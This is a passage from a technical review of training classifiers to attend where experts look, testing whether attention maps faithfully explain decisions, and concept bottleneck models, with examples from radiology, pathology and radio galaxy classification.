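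On 5,000 other photographs, the tuned network matched people better than the original or the shuffled copy on all five measures of region agreement. Its attention was still less concentrated than people's, as measured by entropy, which is lower for more concentrated maps and would be 15.6 bits if attention were spread evenly over the image. Tuning lowered the average from 15.42 to 15.38 bits, closing only about a tenth of the gap to people's average of 14.99. The tuned network also preferred small objects slightly, which the original did not, but this preference was about a third as strong as in people.

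Accuracy did not change measurably on ordinary photographs, distorted ones or objects in unusual positions. Knights describes this as alignment without a loss of accuracy, but the training method made that result likely. Instead of a classification loss, it used a term that kept the network's final summary of each image close to the original network's. The classifier, which Knights left unchanged, uses only that summary. The method therefore discouraged both losses and gains in accuracy, and mainly changed the maps.

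The same approach failed on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The network's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%, and the correlation between its heat maps and people's fell from 0.39 to 0.11. Knights's explanation is that a convolutional network has no separate attention weights to adjust, so training had to alter filters that also store what the network has learned about objects. Poor training settings could also explain the failure, since training worsened even the match with people's heat maps that it was meant to improve.

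If Knights is right, attention gates should make this kind of training easier in convolutional networks. The gates in the radio galaxy network have their own parameters, which researchers could train on the regions astronomers use while keeping the other filters fixed.

### Accuracy and human-like looking

Pan and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for the conflict Fel and colleagues observed, in which improving a network's accuracy makes the way it looks at images less human. They studied it with EVA, their hard-attention network trained only on class labels. They compared EVA's glimpses with recorded human gaze on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. Their main score subtracts the score a network would get by always looking at the centre of the image.

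| Network | Accuracy | Gaze score |
|---|---|---|
| EVA without its convolutional feature extractor | 62.4% | 0.057 |
| EVA with the extractor but without its two control mechanisms | 70.0% | −0.023 |
| Complete EVA | 79.8% | 0.064 |
| EVA-Mobile, with a pre-trained extractor | 76.1% | 0.080 |
| Gazeformer, trained to predict gaze | – | 0.068 |

The first two rows fit the idea of a tax. A network with better features can recognise an object from almost any glimpse, so training puts less pressure on it to choose its glimpses well. But the complete EVA did better than either on both measures. It adds a mechanism that adjusts how widely the network explores and another that limits how much each new glimpse changes its running summary.

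EVA-Mobile fits this idea less well. Pan and colleagues describe its extractor as stronger, which should make its gaze less human, yet it had the highest gaze score in the table. The tradeoff between accuracy and human-like gaze therefore seems to depend on the design. Restricting a network to glimpses can also reduce its accuracy. On a harder set of photographs with 100 classes, EVA-Mobile was 71.9% accurate, compared with 80.4% for a similar extractor that received whole images.

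### Radiologists' gaze

Lee and colleagues trained GazeX, their report-writing model, on 2,442 recordings of five radiologists who dictated their findings while an eye tracker followed their gaze. For each finding a radiologist mentioned, the team clustered the fixations from the preceding 2.5 seconds.

GazeX then learned to predict the clusters for a given finding, to follow the order in which a radiologist looked at them, and to restore that order after the team had shuffled it. These tasks train the model to predict gaze but don't penalize its internal attention weights, so a model could predict a radiologist's gaze correctly and still write its report using other parts of the X-ray.

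The predictions became more expert-like. The correlation between GazeX's predicted gaze positions and the actual ones was 0.63 both horizontally and vertically. For the general-purpose model that GazeX was built on, the correlations were 0.44 horizontally and 0.37 vertically, even after the team had trained that model on boxes drawn from the same gaze data.

The reports seem to have improved too. When Lee and colleagues removed any one of the three tasks, the model identified findings less accurately. GazeX also missed fewer findings than the base model when compared with the majority view of the radiologists.

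It is less clear that the gaze data caused the improvement. The three tasks also gave the model more practice with X-rays and the words radiologists use for them. Training a copy of the model on the same X-rays and words, but with gaze recordings swapped between patients, would separate the two effects. Lee and colleagues did not report such a control.

### Retina specialists' gaze

Li and colleagues give results for several values of λ, so readers can see how steady the benefit is. Their network classified retinal scans as normal or as showing wet macular degeneration, a disease in which abnormal blood vessels leak into the retina. They had recordings of specialists' gaze for 138 scans, and repeatedly trained on four-fifths of the data and validated on the rest.

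| Weight of the gaze term | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 86.07% |
| 0.01 | 84.03% |
| 0.05 | 88.37% |
| 0.1 | 83.47% |
| 0.2 | 86.87% |
| 0.3 | 86.30% |

The best setting beat the network without gaze by 2.3 percentage points, or about three scans out of 138. The settings on either side of it did worse than no gaze, and the five gaze settings averaged 85.8%. If gaze helped, accuracy would probably rise and fall more smoothly as the weight on gaze increased. The results look more like chance. Reporting the same accuracy that was used to choose the best of five settings also exaggerates the benefit.

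In a second version, the network received all five scans of an eye together. Its AUC (how often it ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one) rose from 0.95 to 0.98. Li and colleagues put less emphasis on this result because some of the scans had no gaze data. In their example of how the maps changed, diffuse attention gradually narrows to the structures the specialists looked at. The maps therefore appear to have changed, but the results don't establish that this improved the network's diagnoses.

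They also tested whether the maps helped doctors. Ten residents training as eye specialists read scans before, during and after a period in which they could switch on the network's heat map. Their accuracy was 93%, 89% and 90%, with no significant change, and they were no faster while the heat map was available. Afterwards they spent 28% less time on each eye, but practice could explain this because everyone went through the periods in the same order. The residents' gaze also matched the network's maps less closely during and after the heat-map period than before it.

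In another experiment, eight residents received the heat map together with a draft description of the scan written by a language model. They made 4.76 correct diagnoses per minute, up from 3.40. Much of this gain probably came from the text, since the time spent editing comments fell by 4.8 seconds per eye, while the total time fell by only 3.9 seconds. One resident complained, "Just telling me where to look isn't enough", and others also wanted to know why an area was highlighted.

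### Radiologists' outlines

Outlines record evidence more cleanly than gaze does, because the annotator marks only the abnormality. In *Hybrid Explanation-Guided Learning for Transformer-Based Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2025) used boxes and outlines that three radiologists had verified. Their method, H-EGL, trains a vision transformer to detect four conditions, with a separate attention map for each. They trained it on 3,025 X-rays and tested it on 553.

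The method adds two terms to the classification loss. The expert term is

1 − 2 × overlap ÷ (size of the map + size of the outline + number of false positives)

If an outline covers ten cells and the map highlights ten cells, five of them inside the outline, the term is 1 − 10 ÷ 25 = 0.6. A perfect match gives 0. The other term uses no expert regions and penalises the network for producing similar maps for different conditions.

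Shu and colleagues trained each version five times. F1 combines the share of the network's positive predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

| Terms added to the classification loss | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 68.2% |
| Expert regions | 88.4% | 66.9% |
| Different maps for different conditions | 89.3% | 67.6% |
| Both | 89.3% | 69.4% |

Most of the improvement in AUC came from the term that involved no experts. Adding the expert regions raised the AUC by 0.3 points without that term and did not change it when that term was already present. It lowered F1 in one comparison and raised it in the other, by amounts similar to the variation between training runs.

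Shu and colleagues say the combined method gives maps that fit expert knowledge better, but they judged this by eye from examples. In their illustration, training on expert regions alone removed some false highlights low in the lungs but left one on the left lung. They acknowledge that pushing the model strongly towards human-chosen regions can reduce accuracy.

### Poor regions

Inaccurate regions can make a classifier worse. In *From Attribution to Action*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four collections of everyday photographs, without experts, to train networks to produce Grad-CAM heat maps that matched different targets. One set of targets came from Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that outlines the things in an image. Its outlines sometimes covered the background and missed the object that determined the class.

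| Target for the heat map | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61% | 80.31% | 99.95% | 81.76% |
| The program's outlines | 85.51% | 77.66% | 99.80% | 79.70% |
| The brightness of each pixel | 86.90% | 78.79% | 99.86% | 80.13% |
| Masks learned along with the classifier (ALIGN) | 86.91% | 80.23% | 99.98% | 82.54% |

On all four collections, accuracy was lower with the program's outlines as the attention target than with no target, though on two the difference was tiny. The paper's text nevertheless says that external masks improved performance. Even pixel brightness was a better target than the outlines in every column of the table.

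ALIGN, the paper's own method, does not need people to supply regions. A second, smaller network learns to produce a mask for each image. Its training rewards masks that let the classifier recognise the object from the masked region but not from the rest of the image. ALIGN had the highest accuracy on three of the four collections, but on LabelMe it did no better than a network without a target.

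Hong and colleagues distinguish two faults in a mask. It can include background, which leaves the network free to use misleading cues there, or it can omit part of the object, which discourages the network from using real evidence. They prove that, on familiar data, the best possible classifier using only part of the relevant evidence is never more accurate than the best one using all of it, and is less accurate if the missing part adds information about the class.

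An expert's marks could easily omit regions that can affect the class. An astronomer asked to mark the evidence for an FRII might click on the two hotspots and leave out the faint emission beyond them. That emission affects the measured length of the source and can change its class under the 1974 rule, but a gate trained on the clicks would learn to give it little weight.

### Random regions and planted shortcuts

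Region training could also help for reasons unrelated to the regions. Herrewijnen and colleagues tested this with text, using words that people had highlighted to explain a label in place of image regions. The tasks included judging film reviews and detecting hate speech. As a control, they trained the same networks to attend to an equal number of randomly chosen words, avoiding the highlighted ones where possible.

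The random words often improved accuracy as much as the human highlights did, especially when there were few training examples. Herrewijnen and colleagues suspected that the extra term acts as noise and makes memorising harder. To check, they shuffled the labels so that a network could fit the training data only by memorising it. The ordinary network began memorising after about 100 training steps, but networks with the extra term did not, whether their targets were human highlights or random words.

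They also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the output. Training moved the attention weights towards the highlighted words, but the SHAP estimates did not shift towards them. Either the network's decisions still depended on mostly the same words, or SHAP could not detect the change.

The human highlights did have a clear advantage when the data contained a strong shortcut. Herrewijnen and colleagues changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones question marks. They then tested the networks on unchanged reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed. The table gives F1 scores for BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, when 75% of the training reviews contained the shortcut.

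| Attention target | Unchanged reviews | Reversed punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Human highlights | 0.83 | 0.01 |

With human highlights, BERT did much better when the shortcut was absent, but it still followed the punctuation almost every time the punctuation pointed the wrong way. DeBERTa, a newer model, was trained with a different loss for the mismatch between attention and target. On reversed punctuation, it scored 0.05 with no target, 0.20 with random words as the target and 0.37 with human highlights. Decisions clearly improved in this experiment, and the choice of target words mattered.

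Expert regions are therefore most likely to help when the images contain an easy shortcut outside those regions. In a radio image, this could be an unrelated source near the edge of the frame or a pattern in the background noise. Training on expert regions would do little about the brightness shortcut that Porter and Scaife removed by rescaling MiraBest images. The brightest pixel of an FRII is usually in a hotspot, so a network could rely on that pixel's brightness alone and still produce an attention map that resembles an expert's.

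### Why gaze is an imperfect target

Experts look at many places that they then dismiss. In *GazeXPErT*, Wu, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) recorded 13 readers, six trainees and seven specialists, as they searched for tumours in 346 whole-body scans. Tissue that absorbs a lot of sugar appears bright on these scans. This includes tumours, but also inflamed lymph nodes and a kind of body fat. A reader has to look at each bright spot, compare it with the anatomy and decide whether to reject it. A gaze map therefore gives weight to rejected spots too, and a harmless spot that took a long time to rule out may get more weight than an obvious tumour.

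Even an expert can make the opposite error and look straight at a tumour without noticing it. Wu and colleagues therefore had readers press one key to select a suspicious spot and another to accept or reject it. This separates the places a reader judged to be tumours from those the reader only looked at. Raw gaze carries only part of that information. Wu and colleagues predicted the readers' intentions from it with an AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

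Gaze data also helped a network outline tumours. The overlap between its outlines and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 with gaze data and 0.60 without. But the readers were using their gaze to select tumours, so these recordings probably contain more information about the correct outlines than recordings of ordinary reading would.

The other gaze studies differ in how their target maps treat regions the expert looked at and dismissed. Li and colleagues added up each specialist's gaze over the whole examination, so their maps include everything the specialist considered and rejected. Lee and colleagues used only the gaze from the seconds before each spoken finding. This removes many irrelevant fixations, but it can also remove useful ones, because radiologists don't always mention the areas they checked and found normal, which are the evidence that an X-ray is healthy.

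Eye trackers also miss what people notice at the edge of their vision. In *Interpreting chest radiographs without visual search*, Kundel and Nodine (1975) showed ten radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second, which left no time to look around. The radiologists still detected 70% of the abnormal cases, compared with 97% with unlimited time.

This could be a serious problem for radio galaxies. An astronomer may recognise a small FRII by looking at its centre and noticing a hotspot on either side. The gaze map would then peak at the centre, as it would for an FRI, and a gate trained on it would learn to give the hotspots less weight.

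Pan and colleagues' tests of hard-attention networks also suggest that peripheral information matters. In three older designs, they compared a version that received only a sharp glimpse with one that also received a coarser view of the surroundings. The coarser view made fixations more human-like in all three, as measured by the gaze score, but lowered accuracy by between 0.7 and 5.9 percentage points. A map of fixations does not record this peripheral information.

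Clicks and outlines avoid some of these problems, since experts can mark a hotspot they noticed without looking at it directly and leave out places they dismissed. But marking regions takes extra work, whereas an eye tracker can record experts during their normal reading.

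## Whether an attention map shows what decided the class

Training can make an attention map resemble an expert's, but the map faithfully explains the network's answer only if it shows what determined that answer. In Bowles and colleagues' radio galaxy network, every step after the gates is a weighted sum, so part of this question can be answered with simple arithmetic.

### What each location contributes

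Each feature map i in the trained network therefore has a single number vᵢ, which is how much FRII's lead over FRI grows when that feature's weighted total grows by 1. The lead is

lead = c + Σ aⱼₖ × (Σᵢ vᵢ xᵢⱼₖ)

where c is a constant and the outer sum runs over every location in every gate. A location's contribution is its attention weight times the weighted sum of its features. Positive contributions favour FRII and negative ones favour FRI.

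The table applies this to three imaginary locations with two features each, where v is (1, −1).

| Location | Attention | Features | Weighted sum | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.6 | (0, 2) | −2 | −1.2 |

Location A is the brightest on the attention map but has no net effect on the class because its two features cancel. Location B is the dimmest, yet it supports FRII. If c is 0, the lead is −0.6 and the network outputs FRI, mainly because of location C. The attention map can't show which class a location favours because it shows neither the features nor v.

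Anyone with the trained network can compute the missing numbers and draw a signed contribution map for each gate. The contributions and c add up exactly to the lead.

Pathologists have the same problem with attention maps of microscope slides. Bonnaffé, Hamdy and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond attention*, point out that these maps don't show whether a highlighted region counts for or against a diagnosis, so they combine each patch's attention with a separate prediction score. Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL*, change the network so that the class score is the sum of each patch's contribution. They report accuracy similar to that of ordinary attention pooling.

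In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters that attention weights lack a sign. They trained the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues on sets of handwritten digits, where the class depended on whether a set contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. This rule determines which digits support a label and which count against it. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the attention weights scored 86.8 at picking out supporting digits, compared with 30.6 for random weights. When the score also covered digits that counted against the label, the attention weights scored only 53.1. A method that passed each digit through the network on its own scored 87.7 on that combined measure, so the network contained information that its attention map did not show.

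### Features that include their surroundings

Even an exact contribution map can mislead, because the features at one location contain information from the pixels around it. Each value that enters gate 1 depends on a patch of 46 by 46 pixels. A location in blank sky can therefore have features that respond to a hotspot 20 pixels away, and the hotspot's contribution would appear on the map at the blank location.

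This makes it hard to interpret the published examples, whose attention maps are brighter around the galaxy than on it. The network may be using the lobes, through features computed just beside them, or the amount of empty sky. Contribution maps would be ambiguous in the same way.

Results from pathology suggest that the mixing of information between patches can be severe. Chraki and colleagues checked whether the patches with the most attention were tumour patches, using lymph node slides on which experts had marked the tumours. Ilse and colleagues' method, which processes each patch separately, scored 93.2 out of 100. TransMIL, which uses self-attention to exchange information between patches, scored only 28.2, although it classified the slides slightly better. Its attention may have fallen on ordinary patches that contained information from the tumour after this exchange.

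A contribution also doesn't show what would happen if part of the image changed. Suppose four locations have scores of 0, 1, 2 and 30. Range normalisation gives the third a weight of 0.07. If someone erases the bright spot at the fourth location and its score falls to 0, the third location's weight rises to 1. The effect of erasing the spot on the class is therefore quite different from the spot's original contribution.

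### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first debated these problems in work on text. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information from each word to the others. They reasoned that if attention explains an output, the attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

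Jain and Wallace first compared attention with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. For a recurrent network on film reviews, the rank correlation was about 0.37, meaning that the two measures put a pair of words in the same order roughly 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. They suspected that the correlation is lower in recurrent networks because attention weights apply to features that may contain information from the whole text, while a heat map displays the weights on single words.

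Next, they shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing anything else. The output often barely moved, even when one word had originally received a large weight. For one negative review, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but kept the output almost the same. For that review, the original weights highlighted "waste", and the alternative weights highlighted "was".

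Shuffling did change the output a lot in some cases, such as when medical notes showed that a patient had diabetes, probably because a few words in those notes gave the diagnosis away.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without checking that any trained attention module would produce them. Film reviews average 179 words and the model has only one output, so it is easy to find other weights that give nearly the same result. Finding a second explanation also doesn't prove the first one false.

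They therefore trained a whole network to match the original's outputs while using different attention. The new network matched the outputs, but its attention could not differ from the original's as much as in the text-by-text search. They then tested whether the attention weights were useful in another model by imposing them on a simple network that processed each word separately. The table gives the F1 scores.

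| Task | Original network | Retrained with uniform weights | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, original weights | Simple network, alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

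The original weights helped the simple network on every task, and the alternative weights did much worse on three of the four. The learned weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that they are faithful, because a word can help the simple network without having determined the output of the network that learned the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can offer a plausible explanation, but that researchers should hesitate to treat it as the one faithful account.

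### From text to image gates

The radio galaxy network must also have alternative attention weights, and no experiment is needed to show this. Its three gates produce 29,494 attention weights for each image, but the class depends on a single lead, so a huge number of different maps must give the same lead. In the table of three locations, for example, lowering A's weight from 0.9 to 0 changes nothing. The map therefore isn't the only possible explanation, but this doesn't show that the actual map is misleading.

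Shuffling would be more informative, and it could give a different result than it does for text. Most of a radio image is blank sky, so shuffling would move many of the high weights from the galaxy's neighbourhood to places far from any emission. The outcome would depend on how strongly the features respond to blank sky. The features also mix information over a limited patch, which places them between the two kinds of text network. Jain and Wallace thought that carefully designed convolutional networks might have more reliable attention. Bowles and colleagues didn't run a shuffling test.

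*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) objects on more practical grounds that researchers already have methods designed to find which parts of an input mattered, and that attention has no obvious advantage over them. For the radio galaxy network, the contribution formula is one such method.

### Replacing the map with a uniform one

Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform weights provide an easy first test. Training a network with equal weights everywhere shows whether the task needs attention, and replacing a trained network's attention map with equal weights shows whether that network depends on its map. In a gated network that sums its features, the uniform weight should equal the original map's average, since otherwise the totals would change just because the overall weight did.

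Bowles and colleagues came close to running the first version of the test when they trained a network without gates. It was about as accurate as the gated one, so the gates evidently aren't necessary for the task, but the trained gated network could still depend heavily on them.

Chraki and colleagues' results show that some tasks need attention more than others. The table compares the AUC of attention pooling with that of a plain average over all the patches of a slide.

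| Task | Plain average | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Subtype of breast cancer | 93.2% | 95.3% |
| Subtype of lung cancer | 96.9% | 97.6% |
| TP53 mutation in lung tumours | 74.5% | 74.0% |
| Spread of breast cancer to lymph nodes | 62.5% | 98.7% |

A tumour that has spread to a lymph node may fill only a few patches of the slide, and a plain average of all the patches obscures it, so attention must matter on that task. The other three rows resemble the radio galaxy results, where weighting all locations equally works about as well as attention.

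### Deleting and inserting regions

Deletion and insertion test the map against the network's behaviour. Deletion removes parts of the image one at a time, starting with the most highlighted, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. Insertion starts with an empty image and restores the most highlighted parts first. With a faithful map, confidence should rise quickly, giving a large area.

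Something has to replace the deleted pixels, and the choice can change the result. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested several heat-map methods on a vision transformer that classified breast MRI scans. When they filled the deleted patches with an extreme dark value, deleting in random order gave an area of 0.355, almost the same as the 0.347 for Grad-CAM. The filled image was so unlike a real scan that the network's confidence fell sharply whichever patches they deleted. When they instead blocked the deleted patches inside the transformer's attention, random order gave 0.512, well above Grad-CAM's 0.336.

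*Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports a similar problem after testing nine kinds of filling on 6,000 explanations. Deletion scores depended too much on the filling to be reliable for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Radio galaxies may be an easier case, because image preparation already sets faint sky to zero. A blacked-out patch therefore looks like empty sky, although a cut through a lobe would still leave an unnatural edge.

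Deletion can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either hotspot is enough for the network to classify a source as FRII, deleting one may hardly affect its confidence, even though the network used both. Insertion would detect this, because restoring a single hotspot would raise the confidence sharply. *ReaMIL* (2026) similarly notes that in pathology, highly weighted patches can be redundant and may not be sufficient for the prediction.

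### Randomising the network

In *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers and drew the heat maps again. A network with random parameters has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't be showing what the original network had learned. According to Poolpol and colleagues' summary, some methods were insensitive to the network's parameters or to the labels it had learned from. The maps these methods produce may mostly trace the edges in the image, and they can still look very convincing.

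The radio galaxy network's attention maps would probably pass a basic version of this test, because their patterns developed during training. But passing would only show that the maps depend on what the network learned. In the worked example, the weights at locations A, B and C could all be learned even though A did not help decide the class.

### Results for vision transformers and pathology

Recent tests on transformers suggest that attention maps show some of what the network used, but usually less than other maps do. Poolpol and colleagues tested the last layer's attention and attention rollout, which combines the attention of successive layers to estimate how information reached the output. They scored each map by an area, and a lower area means a more faithful map.

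| Map | Uses the class score | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 0.512 |
| Last-layer attention | No | 0.407 |
| Attention rollout | No | 0.413 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over the classes | No | 0.475 |
| Grad-CAM for one class | Yes | 0.336 |

Attention beat random order. Grad-CAM did best when it used information about which class each region favoured, but did worse than attention once Poolpol and colleagues removed that information. This fits the contribution formula, in which the class weights matter as much as the attention. The classifier was only 57% accurate on three classes, so the ranking might differ for a more accurate one.

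*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) compared attention rollout with three other methods on photographs. Each method's score is the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first, so higher is better. Rollout scored 0.27 on ImageNet and 0.15 on a two-class task, while the best method scored 0.38 and 0.46.

Rollout did much better in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), where a small vision transformer with rollout had less than half the deletion area of either family of convolutional networks. The convolutional networks' maps came from other methods, so the comparison changes both the network and the map method. A network whose confidence falls easily when pixels are removed will get a low deletion area even with a mediocre map. But further tests in the same study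 suggest that the map method accounts for part of the gap.

In pathology, Chraki and colleagues deleted patches in order of attention and found that the confidence of Ilse and colleagues' network did not fall steadily. Their own network, CAR-MIL, did better. It learns a second set of attention weights that stays close to the first but leads to a different prediction, and the difference between the two sets shows which patches support the original prediction. They ranked CAR-MIL's patches by this difference but the older network's by raw attention, so some of the improvement may come from the ranking method. Without changing the network, *xMIL* (2024) traces the prediction back through the layers to separate evidence for and against a class. It gave more faithful maps than earlier methods on four pathology datasets.

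These checks are still uncommon. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) says that pathologists widely use heat maps to validate networks and look for signs of disease, but that researchers have barely investigated whether the maps are valid.

### Expert-like maps that don't change the evidence

A penalty that pulls attention towards experts' regions can make an unfaithful map more plausible. Suppose a network classifies a galaxy using noise in the blank sky rather than the galaxy's hotspots. The penalty raises the attention on the hotspots and lowers it on the sky, but training can compensate by making the sky features stronger, so that the noise still decides the class.

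| Location | Stage | Attention | Weighted sum of features | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotspots | Before | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank sky | Before | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hotspots | After | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank sky | After | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

The later attention map looks like one an astronomer would draw, but the classifier still gets all its evidence from the sky. Something similar may have happened in Herrewijnen and colleagues' text experiments, where attention shifted toward the words people had highlighted but a separate estimate of each word's importance did not.

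*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends checking attention maps against the regions experts mark and testing whether the maps stay stable across scanners and hospitals. The comparison with experts would miss the fault in this example, because the later map would match the experts' regions, but deleting the sky would reveal it.

A penalty on Grad-CAM maps may be harder to evade, because Grad-CAM includes the effect of each feature on the class score, so stronger background features would show up in the map. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained networks so that their Grad-CAM maps matched outlines of the object in each image, and compared them with networks trained on rougher regions supplied by a general-purpose model. The networks trained on accurate outlines had a 39% lower deletion area and a 35% higher insertion area, with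 similar accuracy.

This is good evidence that plausibility and faithfulness can improve together, but it is less clear how much the networks' use of the image changed. Deleting the whole object would probably reduce almost any network's confidence, so a map that covers the object should score well even if training changed only the map. Applying the same outlines to the ordinary networks would distinguish the two explanations, but the main results come from testing each network only with its own map.

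*GLIMPSE* (2025) shows why this control matters. It ran deletion and insertion tests on models that answer questions about images, using both maps of where people looked and maps from the models. The human maps scored better than the models' raw attention on all six measures, though they contained no information about the models. A map can therefore get a good deletion score by marking where the useful evidence in an image usually is.

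### What explanations do to experts' decisions

People may use even a faithful explanation badly. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied tasks in which attention agreed well with other measures of importance. They concluded from experiments with people that, even in these tasks, attention maps were not effective at increasing trust in a model or reliance on it.

For experts, the more serious concern is that a convincing heat map will make them accept wrong advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* by asking 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. Some clinicians saw only the AI model's predictions, and others also saw heat maps. Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

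| Advice | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without any advice, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. Advice from the biased model lowered their accuracy considerably, and the heat maps neither worsened this drop nor significantly reduced it. This is evidence against both the fear that heat maps make bad advice more persuasive and the hope that experts will use them to catch a faulty model.

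The kind of explanation can affect how quickly experts accept advice. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. One group saw the relevant area marked on the X-ray, and the other saw a comparison with typical examples of the diagnosis. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area were more accurate. But they also tended to accept the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a marked area is worse than no explanation.

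The physicians' ratings did not reveal the effect, since the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt in their diagnoses. Asking astronomers whether they like a network's attention maps would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how often the maps lead them to accept a wrong class.

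## Building expert concepts and examples into the classifier

An attention map can show where a network's evidence came from, but not which property the network used there, such as a hotspot's brightness or texture. Other designs represent the evidence in terms an expert might use, either as named properties or as similarities to example parts.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a classifier into two steps in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. First, a network scores the image on each concept in a list that people drew up in advance. A second, smaller model then computes the class from those scores, which are called the bottleneck because they are the second model's only information about the image.

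Suppose a radio galaxy classifier first scores a galaxy on three concepts. Its second step multiplies each concept score by a learned weight and adds the results to get the FRII score minus the FRI score.

| Concept | Weight | Network's score | Contribution | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot at the end of a lobe | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Brightest emission near the centre | −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
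| Jets that fade outwards | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| FRII's lead | | | −0.9 | 1.5 |

The network classifies the source as FRI, with an output of 0.29 for FRII. An astronomer sees from the scores that the network has missed a hotspot, perhaps because it is faint. Changing the hotspot score from 0.2 to 1 raises the FRII output to 0.82, which changes the class to FRII. An attention gate has no equivalent control, because the astronomer could raise the weight at the hotspot but could not label it as a hotspot.

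The training images need concept labels as well as class labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using the concept labels. Independent training trains the second step on the true concept labels, while sequential training trains it on the concept scores from the trained first step. Joint training trains both steps at once, so the class labels can also influence the concept scores.

They tested the design on knee X-rays, graded from 0 to 3 for arthritis using ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts such as wing colour.

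| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the X-rays and increased it by a few percentage points on the birds. It also reduced reliance on image backgrounds. When Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and swapped the backgrounds for testing, the ordinary network's error rate was 63% and the joint model's was 48%.

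Correcting two concepts per X-ray lowered the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A program, not a radiologist, made these corrections by copying in the dataset's own concept labels. For the birds, it copied the values typical of each bird's species, which gave the model a hint about the answer.

Accuracy on the same bird collection has since risen to 86.7%, as Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues report in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). Corrections still help. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), they raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2% on birds and from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet. On birds, they fixed 61% of the errors but also changed 10% of the correct answers.

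The benefit is less consistent when people make the corrections. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two studies with 705 participants, who judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. The model was right on 80% of the items they saw.

On the emails, participants were 76% accurate alone, 81% with the model's answer and 83% when they also saw its concepts. The difference between the last two was not significant, and being able to edit the concepts did not help further. When the model was wrong, however, seeing the concepts raised accuracy from 55% to 68%. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models improve decisions only when the task seems difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the controls. Classifying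 radio galaxies is probably difficult enough, but astronomers may disagree about what counts as a hotspot.

### Leakage

A correction makes sense only if the score measures what its name describes. Leakage occurs when a concept score carries extra information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, by comparing the score Ĉ with the true concept label C. The score leaks if it reveals more about the class Y than the label does:

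I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

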